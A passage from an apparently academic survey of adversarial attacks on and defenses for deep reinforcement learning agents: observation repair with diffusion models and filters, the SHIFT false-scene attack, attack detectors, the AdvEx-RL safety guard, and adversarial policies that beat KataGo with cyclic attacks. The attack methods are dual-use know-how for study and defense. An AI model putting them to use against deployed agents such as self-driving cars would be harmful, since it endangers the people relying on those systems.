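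If the screen goes black in Pong, for example, the Q-values for clean input may be meaningless because the agent never learned them from a black screen. The Q-values for corrupted input can reflect what usually works when the screen shows nothing useful, such as keeping the paddle near the middle.

CIQ requires training a new agent, so it lacks the main practical advantage of repair. It also depends on the kinds of interference used in training. An adaptive attacker could try to make the network classify a corrupted observation as clean, which would lead it to use the wrong Q-values.

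### Reconstruction with diffusion models

For images, Sun and Zheng use a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise. During training, the network receives clean screens with random noise of varying strength added and learns to predict that noise. To repair an observation, the defender adds a little noise to the received screen, and the model then removes noise over several steps. The added noise helps mask the attacker's pattern, much as in randomized smoothing, but this method doesn't provide a certificate.

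Repairing observations works because changing thousands of pixels independently almost never produces a screen that the game could show. The repair model has learned what real screens look like, so it moves the image back toward one of them. The defender does not need to know the attacker's budget.

The full method, DP-DQN, also retrains the policy. It produces several possible repaired screens and picks the action with the best worst-case value,

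a = argmaxₐ min over m in M of Q(m, a),

where M is now the set of repaired screens. CARRL uses a similar rule, but over every state within the budget.

On Pong at ε = 15/255, the learned attack PA-AD reduced SA-DQN's score to −20 and WocaR's to −21, while DP-DQN scored 19.3. An ordinary DQN given one repaired screen scored 18.8, and an agent that chose the best worst-case action without repair scored −21, so nearly all the protection came from the repair. The comparison somewhat disadvantages SA-DQN and WocaR, which must be trained for a particular attack size and usually fail against much larger attacks.

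Repair alone was less reliable in a grid world where an agent had to find gold and avoid a bomb. The observation there is a position, and a slightly false position still looks valid. Sun and Zheng used a recurrent network to estimate the position from the agent's history, then gave the estimate to an ordinary DQN. Under a PGD attack, this agent earned 46 on average, with a standard deviation of 134 over ten episodes. An agent that was also trained to choose the action with the best worst-case outcome across several estimates earned 176, with a standard deviation of 16.

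### An ensemble of simple filters for driving

*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) protects a DQN agent in a driving simulator by combining three filters that need much less computation. The agent reads 25 numbers and chooses to change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. One filter adds random noise to the observation. Another is a small autoencoder trained on 5,000 clean observations. The last uses *principal component analysis* (PCA), which keeps the main patterns of variation in clean data and discards the rest. The policy receives the average of the three results.

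The table gives the mean reward and collision rate over 100 episodes in two scenarios, driving on a highway and merging into traffic. The attack is FGSM, applied at every step.

| Condition | Highway: reward | collisions | Merge: reward | collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| FGSM, no filter | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| FGSM, random noise | 6.57 | 0.25 | 7.85 | 0.39 |
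| FGSM, autoencoder | 6.94 | 0.24 | 7.83 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, PCA | 7.15 | 0.26 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, all three | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

The average did far better than any single filter. Mohan and colleagues suggest that the filters make up for each other's failures, but they did not test this explanation. Averaging can reduce errors that point in different directions, but it cannot remove the attack completely. The noise filter passes on the attacker's whole perturbation, so a third of it would remain in the average even if the other two filters removed it perfectly.

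The attack was also weak, because it used the gradient of the policy alone and ignored the filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could easily compute a gradient through all three, since PCA is linear, the autoencoder is a small network, and the noise averages out over repeated draws. Mohan and colleagues plan to test PGD and other attacks. They did not run the ensemble without an attack, so its effect on normal driving is unknown.

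### When the false observation looks real

These filters and diffusion models work best when the attack leaves traces that would not appear in a real scene. SHIFT, the attack introduced in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), avoids such traces by using a diffusion model to generate a realistic image with a different meaning. For example, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk might receive an image of the same street without the pedestrian.

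SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O edits the current scene and stays close to what is really happening. SHIFT-I invents a consistent sequence of events, such as one in which the car has already passed the crosswalk.

The main tests covered five defenses, including SA-DQN, WocaR and two kinds of diffusion-based repair, DP-DQN and DMBP. DMBP reconstructs the current state from the history of observations and leaves the policy unchanged. With an attack at every step, no defense came close to restoring normal performance. The agents with diffusion-based repair usually did better than the others against SHIFT-O. In the driving simulator, they earned about half of an ordinary DQN's reward of 40 without an attack, while the other agents earned a quarter or less. Against SHIFT-I, both repaired agents earned less than 7 in the simulator and lost almost every point in Pong.

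Sun and Zheng observed that an agent can score about 21 in Freeway by always moving forward, whatever the screen shows, so the Freeway scores are weak evidence that the defenses work. Most of the defended agents scored between 15 and 22 under SHIFT, compared with 34 for an ordinary DQN without an attack. DP-DQN scored only 10.6 under SHIFT-I, slightly less than the undefended DQN under the same attack. Repair may even have helped the attacker in this case, since the false screens fitted the patterns the diffusion model had learned.

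The defenses worked better when SHIFT-O attacked only a quarter of the steps. Agents with repaired observations then kept 82 to 91% of an ordinary DQN's clean score in Freeway and in the shooting game Doom. In Pong they still lost clearly, scoring about −9 to −10.

SHIFT assumes a powerful attacker who knows the policy and its defenses, sees the true state at every moment, and can replace the whole image. The paper's claim to break all known defenses is too broad, because its main tests included no smoothed policy and no agent trained against a learned attacker. But the results show that a defense that works against pixel noise may not work against false scenes. At ε = 15/255, the older attacks PGD and PA-AD left DP-DQN with about 29 points in Freeway, far more than SHIFT did.

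When SHIFT-O removes an object, the object vanishes abruptly, so a system that compares successive frames might notice. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but its images drift away from the true scene, and a single trustworthy observation could expose it. Sun and colleagues know of no attack that changes the meaning of a scene, fits the agent's history and stays close to the true scene at once. A car with an independent sensor that the attacker cannot reach would therefore have a much better chance of resisting these attacks than one that only cleans its camera images.

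### What repair costs

Repair avoids retraining the policy, but setting it up takes a lot of data. Xiong and colleagues recorded 10 million observations for each smaller robot and 20 million for Ant, twice as many steps as Zhang and colleagues needed to train ATLA agents on the same robots. Collecting these recordings is safer than ATLA training because the robot never acts under attack. But the recordings come from one policy in one environment, so a major change to either may require recording and training again.

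The detect-and-denoise method reduced reward by at most 9% on clean input. DP-DQN with an ordinary diffusion model lost more, scoring 28.8 in Freeway compared with 34 for an unprotected DQN. With a faster diffusion model, it scored 31.2. Some of DP-DQN's loss may come from its cautious choice of actions rather than from repair errors.

Every repair method also adds computation between the sensor and the action. The three driving filters are small, and the robots' detector is one recurrent network that runs at every time step. A diffusion model usually has to run several times for each observation. Sun and Zheng acknowledge that this makes their agent slow and recommend models that need fewer diffusion steps. Xiong and colleagues report no delay measurements. Most simulators pause until the agent acts, so a slow defense doesn't reduce the reward, but a car traveling at 30 meters per second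 moves 3 meters during a delay of a tenth of a second.

An average clean return can also hide mistakes in unusual situations. A model trained on normal driving may have had very few examples of pedestrians stepping onto a highway, so it might treat a pedestrian there as an error and remove them from the image, even without an attack. Testers should therefore measure clean performance separately in rare and dangerous situations, where a wrong repair does the most harm.

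## Adding a detector or guard model

A detector raises an alarm when something looks wrong, without changing the policy or its observations. A guard model can also replace the agent's action. Detectors for image classifiers usually have only a single image to examine, but detectors for agents can also use the history of frames, actions and rewards, and an attack can leave traces in any of these.

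### Predicting the next frame

In Pong, the next screen can be predicted closely from the last few screens and the agent's latest action. Lin, Liu and colleagues trained a network to make this prediction in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017). At each step, the policy computes action probabilities for both the predicted frame and the received one. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

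Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 0.8 to up, 0.1 to stay and 0.1 to down for the predicted frame, but 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the received frame. The absolute differences add up to 1.4. Without an attack, the probabilities for the received frame might be 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, for a total difference of 0.1. Comparing actions makes more sense than comparing pixels, because a perturbation of 0.003 per pixel can be smaller than the predictor's ordinary errors. The earlier frames may also contain perturbations, but Lin and colleagues argue that these have little effect on the predictor because the attacker designed them to mislead the policy.

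Lin and colleagues tested DQN agents in five Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man) and trained the predictor on a million frames per game. The attacks were FGSM, a version of FGSM that takes many small steps, and a slower method by Carlini and Wagner, all at ε = 0.003 and applied at half of the time steps. Visual foresight did better overall than three detectors designed for single images. They plotted *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, against *recall*, the share of attacks that raise an alarm. They did not give a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which makes the method hard to compare with later detectors.

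In Pong, the detector improved as the frame predictor became more accurate. The method therefore suits games and controlled settings better than a busy street, where the next image is much harder to predict.

In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) later rebuilt visual foresight and tested it against *universal perturbations*, which are fixed patterns that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every frame. In Pong, the defended agent kept its perfect score of 21 under FGSM, even at a perturbation size of ε = 0.05, but scored 0.7, 0.4 and −21 under three universal perturbations at ε = 0.01. In Freeway, the same three attacks reduced its score from 32 to between 21 and 26.

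### Unusual sequences of actions

Tekgul and colleagues' own detector, AD3 (Action Distribution Divergence Detector), uses only the agent's actions, not the screen. The way a trained agent follows one action with another tends to be similar across episodes, and an attack disrupts this pattern.

Suppose that "up" normally follows "up" with probability 0.9, but does so only half the time under attack. The *KL divergence* measures how far the current probabilities q are from the normal ones p:

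Σₐ q(a) · ln(q(a)/p(a)) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

The divergence is measured in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if the two sets of probabilities were the same. AD3 makes this comparison for every pair of successive actions.

The detector needs no examples of attacks. It learns the normal probabilities from 12 clean episodes, then sets the threshold based on how much the divergence varies in 24 more. During a new episode, it updates the divergence at every step and compares it with the threshold over a time window.

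The divergence is unreliable early in an episode. If the true probability that "up" follows "up" is 0.9, there is about a 7% chance that it follows only seven or fewer of the first ten "up" actions. Seven already gives a divergence of 0.15. AD3 therefore ignores the first 400 steps in Pong. Each step lasts four frames, so the agent plays for about 27 seconds before an alarm is possible.

Tekgul and colleagues tested AD3 on DQN, A2C and PPO agents in Pong, Freeway and Breakout. They ran five attacks at ε = 0.01, each over ten episodes. In Pong, precision and recall were perfect for every agent and attack. In Freeway, they were perfect in 12 of the 15 combinations of agent and attack, but the detector caught only 50% and 60% of the episodes under two attacks on the PPO agent. Results were worst for the DQN agent in Breakout, where precision was 0.7 against four of the attacks, and both precision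 and recall were 0.2 against the fifth.

A precision of 0.7 means three alarms in ten were false. If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked episodes and AD3 caught every attack, about four in ten clean episodes set off an alarm. These figures may be optimistic, because Tekgul and colleagues searched for the best-scoring settings for each agent and game. Someone who doesn't know which attacks to expect can't tune the detector this way.

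### An unexpected fall in advantage

Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, used the agent's rewards as the signal. Their agent has two sub-policies, one for normal conditions and one for attacks, and a "master" network that chooses between them. The master doesn't receive the observation. It receives only an estimate of the advantage under each sub-policy, which in its simplest form is

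r + γ·V(s′) − V(s).

The advantage compares what happened with what the agent expected. Suppose the agent values its current state at 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If it receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state it values at 9.2, the advantage is 1 + 9.1 − 10 = 0.1, about as expected. If it receives no reward and reaches a state it values at 4, the advantage is about −6. A run of large negative advantages suggests that something is wrong, and the master can switch to the other sub-policy.

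Havens and colleagues call the method a *meta-learned advantage hierarchy*, because the master learns when to switch between two sub-policies that learn how to act. All three learn while attacks come and go, so the defender doesn't need to know the attack in advance. Having two sub-policies also keeps the attack from disrupting what the agent learns in normal conditions. A single policy has to compromise between accurate and false readings, and may handle both badly.

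They first measured this benefit with a master that always knew whether an attack was under way. When attacks came in long stretches, an ordinary PPO agent later earned 47% of its normal return in tests without an attack, while the agent with two sub-policies earned 99%. On Hopper, the ordinary agent did better than the two-policy agent during attacks but worse without them.

Havens and colleagues then let the master learn to recognize attacks on an inverted pendulum, with 5,000 steps of false readings followed by 10,000 steps of clean ones. After some training, the master mostly used one sub-policy during attacks and the other between them. They did not report detection or false-alarm rates. Their attacks were also weak, since they added random noise or a constant bias without using the policy's weights.

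The master can detect an attack only after it has reduced the reward. The method also needs a reward signal during operation, which a deployed robot may not have. A heavier load or a slippery floor could also lower the advantage, so an alarm would not show that the agent had been attacked, although switching policies might still help.

### Checking a single observation

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, need no history. Their detector measures how the policy's loss curves around the current observation. The loss is J(s) = −log π(a* | s), where a* is the action the policy prefers. The detector changes the observation by a small step η along the signs of the gradient and computes

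L = J(s + η) − [J(s) + ∇J(s)·η].

The part in brackets is the loss that a straight line would predict, so L measures how far the real loss differs from that prediction. Suppose the loss is 0.10 before the step and the line predicts 0.14 after it. L is −0.06 if the real loss after the step is 0.08, and −0.005 if it is 0.135.

L was usually clearly negative on clean frames and higher on attacked ones. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen explain that an attacker searches near one observation for a point where the loss for a wrong action is as low as possible. At such a minimum, the loss can't bend sharply downward, because a small further step would have lowered it more. Training adjusts the network's weights over many states and doesn't search for a minimum around each one. Their proof assumes that the attacker has found an exact local minimum, which real attacks often don't find, but the measurements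 agreed with the prediction.

The defender records L during a clean run and sets the threshold so that 1% of clean frames cause a false alarm. The table gives the percentage of attacked frames that the detector caught at this threshold in seven Atari games. The last column shows the range for an older detector from image classification.

| Attack | Pong | Worst game | Best game | Older detector |
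|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 99 | 100 | 26–91 |
| FGSM in many steps with momentum | 100 | 91 | 100 | 50–93 |
| Nesterov momentum | 100 | 87 | 100 | 52–93 |
| DeepFool | 89 | 86 | 100 | 23–61 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 85 | 71 | 99 | 0–12 |
| Elastic net | 74 | 69 | 94 | 1–21 |

The Carlini and Wagner attack and the elastic net attack were the hardest to detect. Both minimize the perturbation, while FGSM uses the largest one allowed. Testing a detector only on FGSM would therefore make it look much better than it is.

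The detector needs no training on attacks, and only one gradient and two runs of the policy per frame. Visual foresight and AD3 came earlier, although Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen describe their detector as the first method for detecting adversarial manipulation in deep reinforcement learning. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested only detection, not what the agent should do after an alarm.

Wu and colleagues describe a simpler check on single observations for agents that plan paths with Q-learning. Like one of the driving filters above, it uses PCA. It measures how badly a new observation fits the main patterns in normal data. Suppose two sensors normally give the same reading. If they read 0.5 and 0.3, the closest normal pair is 0.4 and 0.4, and the error is the distance between the two pairs, about 0.14. They report that detection rates stayed high across perturbation sizes. But the check can't detect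 a false observation that fits the normal patterns, such as the realistic false scenes that SHIFT produces.

### Why error rates per frame mislead

If an Atari agent makes 15 decisions a second, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise a false alarm on clean frames roughly every 7 seconds. To reduce this to one an hour, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.002%. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's detection rates would be lower at that setting, possibly much lower.

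Precision can mislead too, because it depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacked frames and wrongly flags 1% of clean frames. If half the frames are under attack, as in the tests of visual foresight, 99% of its alarms are correct. If one frame in 1,000 is under attack, only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

One remedy is to combine several frames, for example by responding only when the detector flags at least five of the last ten. If errors on different frames were independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per frame would fall to about one in 40 million for each group of ten, and a detector that catches 71% of attacked frames would still recognize a continuous attack in 96% of the groups. But successive frames look alike, so false alarms tend to cluster and the improvement would be smaller. The agent also has to act on several attacked frames before the system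 responds, and an attack on a single frame cannot trigger a response by itself.

### After the alarm

How much a false alarm hurts performance depends on what the agent does next. With visual foresight, the policy acts on the predicted frame instead of the received one, much as detect-and-denoise gives the policy a repaired observation. If the prediction is good, a false alarm has almost no effect. Lin and colleagues found that agents using predicted frames kept most of their reward even when many steps were attacked, while agents that took a random action after each alarm did much worse.

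The system can also hand control to another policy, as in the method of Havens and colleagues. This works only if the second policy can act usefully on the information it has. If a detector flags a car's camera input, a second policy could use radar to slow down and pull over, but one that relies on the same camera would have the same problem as the first.

The last option is to suspend the task when the detector raises an alarm. Tekgul and colleagues did this in Pong with AD3, and counted a game as lost only if the opponent reached 21 points before any alarm. By this measure, the agent lost none of its ten games under any of the five attacks at ε = 0.02. An SA-DQN agent, trained for smaller perturbations of about 0.004, lost at least nine of ten under each attack. But an agent whose detector raised an alarm in every game would also never lose, so the result is meaningful only because AD3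 had no false alarms in Pong. Suspending the game also doesn't win back lost points, and a self-driving car can't safely stop dead on a highway.

### AdvEx-RL: overriding unsafe actions

A guard can also check the agent's actions without first deciding whether there is an attack. One way is to build the guard from a model of the environment, though its reliability then depends on the model's accuracy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) learns how the other agents in an arena move by observing them, adds this behavior to a model of the arena, and uses the model to compute a *shield* that keeps the learning agent safe.

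Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023), in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a guard called AdvEx-RL by first training an agent to be as unsafe as possible. The method has three steps:

1. Train an adversary that earns reward for violating safety rules, for example by driving into walls. Its critic, Q_adv(s, a), learns to estimate how much harm will follow an action.
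2. Train a safety policy to behave as differently as possible from the adversary and to move toward states where the expected harm is low.
3. In operation, let the ordinary task policy propose an action a. If Q_adv(s, a) exceeds a threshold, the safety policy's action replaces it.

The safety policy needs both goals in the second step. If the adversary steers left into a wall, steering right is different but may also lead into a wall.

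Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the shortest route to the goal passes close to a wall. The task policy proposes going straight ahead, and the critic estimates the expected harm at 0.6. The guard therefore uses the safety policy's action, which turns away from the wall. The task policy regains control once it proposes an action with estimated harm below 0.3. Because the critic estimates harm as if the adversary chose all later actions, the guard may also block actions that a competent policy could take safely. The threshold controls how cautious the guard is, and Rahman and colleagues set it separately for each environment.

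The guard can be attached to any task policy without retraining the policy. Rahman and colleagues tested the guard on a maze, two navigation tasks and environments from Safety Gym, a set of tasks with hazards to avoid. They disturbed the agents' actions with two white-box attacks and changed the physics. They report that AdvEx-RL consistently beat seven alternatives and had an average safety score of over 75% when the physics varied ten times more than before.

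This score measures how much of the maximum episode length passes before the first violation. A score of 75% doesn't mean that 75% of the episodes were free of accidents, because an agent that crashed three quarters of the way through every episode would get the same score. An agent that never moved could score 100%, so Rahman and colleagues also measured progress toward the goal.

An agent with this design can get stuck. The safety policy may move the agent away from a wall, the task policy then sends it straight back, and the two can repeat this forever. Rahman and colleagues call this a *deadlock*. They note that it can be acceptable for an expensive robot that a person will rescue, but the robot still fails at its task.

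*xSRL* (2024) uses an adversary to find where an agent needs correction. It summarizes 500 episodes of the agent's behavior as a graph and identifies the states most critical for safety. It then forces the agent to take harmful actions in those states, at varying rates, over another 500 episodes. Users can see which mistakes lead to safety violations and design a policy to correct them.

An agent that keeps a high return under attack may still need a guard. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) tested a version of SA-PPO on tasks with safety constraints. The agents lost little reward under attack but violated the constraints in most environments.

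AdvEx-RL's reported tests covered disturbed actions and altered physics, but not false observations. If the guard's critic receives the same falsified observation as the task policy, it may rate a dangerous action as safe, for example because the observation shows an empty road. A guard against observation attacks needs at least one sensor that the attacker can't reach. To stop action attacks too, it has to check the command after the point where the attacker can change it.

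### Where detection fails

Short episodes leave a detector little time to collect evidence. Under attack, a Breakout game can end after 112 steps, before AD3 would even start with the settings used for Pong. Tekgul and colleagues therefore shortened AD3's initial waiting period to 60 steps and its window to 40 for Breakout, but the divergence was still unstable at that point, which explains the many false alarms.

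AD3 has difficulty detecting rare attacks because it measures the whole episode so far. In the earlier example, "up" followed "up" half the time under attack instead of 90% of the time. If the attacker attacks only a quarter of the steps, that share is 80% overall, and the divergence drops from 0.51 to 0.04. Some attacks that AD3 missed in Freeway changed only 20 to 30% of the actions, and the agent's return stayed high, so missing them did little harm. But the strategically timed attack described at the beginning did as much damage by attacking 25% of the steps as by attacking all of them.

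A targeted attack may need even fewer steps if it only has to put the agent in one dangerous state. Tekgul and colleagues did not test such attacks. A detector that checks every frame has a better chance of catching them, but the system has to respond before the damage is done. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's detector also caught fewer attacks in all seven games when the attacker took the detector into account.

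## Defending against hostile opponents: the case of Go

An *adversarial policy* is an opponent that has learned to make one particular victim fail using only legal moves, without tampering with the victim's sensors or motor commands. The victim sees exactly what its opponent does but still responds badly. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, call this a natural adversarial example and treat it separately from attacks that perturb observations.

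### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that another group had trained for two-player games. The robots had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps by *self-play*, in which an agent practices against versions of itself or its training partner. The attacker couldn't read the victim's weights but could play against it any number of times. As with an observation attack, the fixed victim is part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker can learn with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the length of the victim's training.

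In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out what the runner was reacting to, Gleave and colleagues masked the blocker's position in the runner's observation, replacing it with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games, so the blocker had been winning by influencing the runner through its observations rather than by getting in its way. Masking made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of games.

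Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behavior alone doesn't explain the runner's losses. The attacker had to find particular postures that made this runner fail.

The attack was less reliable in other games. In sumo, a robot loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the center of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did. It did much worse when four-legged robots played the same game. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the adversary controlled only 15 of the numbers its victim observed, compared with 24 for the humanoids. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of controlling fewer numbers.

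They then retrained the runner against the adversarial blocker, which cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But the runner forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this problem, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before. New adversaries trained against the two retrained runners won at least as often as the first one had. They had to switch to tripping the runner by lying in its path, apparently because retraining had removed the original confusion.

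### Why a true observation defeats the earlier defenses

The attacker in an SA-MDP falsifies the agent's observations, but here the agent observes the true state. Even a valid certificate that no perturbation within ε can change the runner's action would not keep the runner from falling over, because its action in the true state is already wrong.

Making the policy less sensitive to small changes in its input doesn't solve the problem of hostile opponents either. An opponent with a simulated body can move its arms and legs by far more than ε, the usual bound on perturbations. In Go, a single stone can decide whether a large group survives, so a good policy sometimes has to respond sharply to a change at one point on the board.

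An input filter has no perturbation to remove. If it changes an unusual but true observation into a more familiar one, the agent loses information. The masking test shows that losing information can help against one attacker, but the runner did worse against the ordinary blocker. A Go program that couldn't see some of its opponent's stones would be much worse off.

Gleave and colleagues found that the adversary produced unusual activity inside the victim's network, which a detector might notice. But random opponents, which were mostly harmless, produced activity that was almost as unusual, so the detector might flag them too. After an alarm, the agent would still need to find a better move.

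The remaining option is to train the agent against hostile opponents. RARL also trains in a zero-sum game, but its adversary applies forces to the robot's body, whereas a Go opponent must follow the same rules as the victim.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses moves by combining a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches, and at 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

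The attack trains a second network in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker trains only on its own moves, since the aim is to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. When searching ahead, the attacker uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, whereas ordinary self-play search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the searching player does. The attacker can therefore plan to take advantage of mistakes that a competent opponent would never make. It starts against an early, weak version of KataGo and moves on to stronger versions and deeper search as it improves.

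The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the computer rules KataGo played under gave it no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against the network without search. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

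The researchers repeated the attack against the repaired program and found a deeper weakness. In Go, a connected group of stones leaves the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, but it doesn't detect the danger. It typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the capture.

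This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo without search, and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. Against the original program, it won 97.3% at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. Search helps, but it is far too slow a defense, since a single move at 10 million visits can take more than an hour on a good home computer. Two perfect players alternating colors could each expect to win half their games, so with a 97% loss rate, KataGo's worst case is far from perfect play.

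Training the attacker took about 2,200 days on one V100 graphics card, or 14% of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimated for KataGo. The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the attacker is not a good Go player and loses to human amateurs. A ranking by general skill therefore does little to predict who would win a particular match.

People can use the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would normally let a human professional beat any opponent. Others have used the attack against FineArt, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Sai. Keeping a program's weights secret therefore gives little protection if the program shares a weakness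 with a public one.

### Three attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's official training started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The original attacker won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network, even at 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for about 1,150 more GPU days, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

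In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more training of this kind, repeated rounds of attack and defense, or a different type of network would work better. They froze each defended program and trained new attackers against it. The table gives the results. Attackers always used 600 visits, and their compute includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker they started from.

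| Defense | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's compute, % of defender's | Attacker's wins, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 6 | 91 |
| | Cyclic | 4,096 | 13 | 65 |
| | Same cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 13 | 27 |
| Adversarial positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 9 | 75 |
| | Same cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 9 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 26 | 59 |
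| | Same attacker | 65,536 | 26 | 42 |
| | Separate attacker from an early start | 512 | 5 | 81 |
| | Separate attacker from the original cyclic attack | 512 | 9 | 91 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 467 | 78 |

For comparison, an exact copy of the defender would take 100% of the defender's compute and win half its games against the defender. Most of the attackers won more often than that with a small fraction of the compute.

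**Training on adversarial positions.** As players found new versions of the cyclic attack, KataGo's developer kept adding adversarial positions to its training, until they made up a few tenths of a percent of the starting positions. Tseng and colleagues still beat the December 2023 network with another cyclic attack and with a new kind of attack. In the new one, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then recapture one, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attacker can then revive a group that had seemed dead. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under the rule and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

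In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Three months later, Tseng and colleagues could still train a cyclic attacker that won 75% of games against the current network at 4,096 visits. Its ring was larger and longer than the one in the original attack.

The second defense resembles ATLA. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. Games against the attacker made up 18% of KataGo's training games, a far larger share than in the official program, and the rest were self-play to preserve its normal skill. KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker at 256 visits, and the final version also beat the earlier attackers.

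But the ninth and last attacker, trained after KataGo's last update, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Two more attackers from outside the series also succeeded at 512 visits. One of them, which started from an early, non-cyclic attacker, rediscovered a cyclic attack. It won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so the defense made some attacks much less effective against deeper search. The defense also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The original KataGo won 66% of games against the defended version when both used 4,096 visits.

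One possible defense is to use a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board. KataGo's developer suspected that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. A *vision transformer* can compare distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

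The original cyclic attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After more training it won 78%, even at 65,536 visits, so convolution is not the sole cause of the vulnerability. Most of the 467% compute figure comes from training the original attacker. The additional training took about 410 GPU days, compared with 563 for the transformer. Tseng and colleagues report that ResTNet, a hybrid of the two network types, was more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable. They suspect self-play is a cause, since it gives an agent little reason to explore positions that a similar opponent would never create.

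People can still counter all of these attacks easily. An amateur can defeat the cyclic attacks by capturing the group inside the ring, and the gift attack by not giving away the stones.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) uses the May 2024 network as an expert judge of positions from games between strong players. The cyclic weakness probably matters little here, since years of public use before the attack had not exposed it. It would matter a great deal if someone chose the positions to mislead the network.

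### Game-theoretic retraining and neutral attackers

PATROL, a 2023 defense, treats retraining as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other chooses its best reply. The defender looks for a policy that performs well both at its normal task and against the attacker's best reply. Suppose one policy wins 95% of normal games but only 10% against the attacker's best reply, while another wins 88% of normal games and 60% against the best reply. A defender who gives both results equal weight would choose the second policy. PATROL's theory covers only two-player zero-sum games.

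Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested it against attackers that theory doesn't cover. These attackers are bystanders, such as other cars on a highway or neutral soldiers in the video game StarCraft II. They don't take part in the victim's task or attack the victim directly, but they can affect it through their shared environment.

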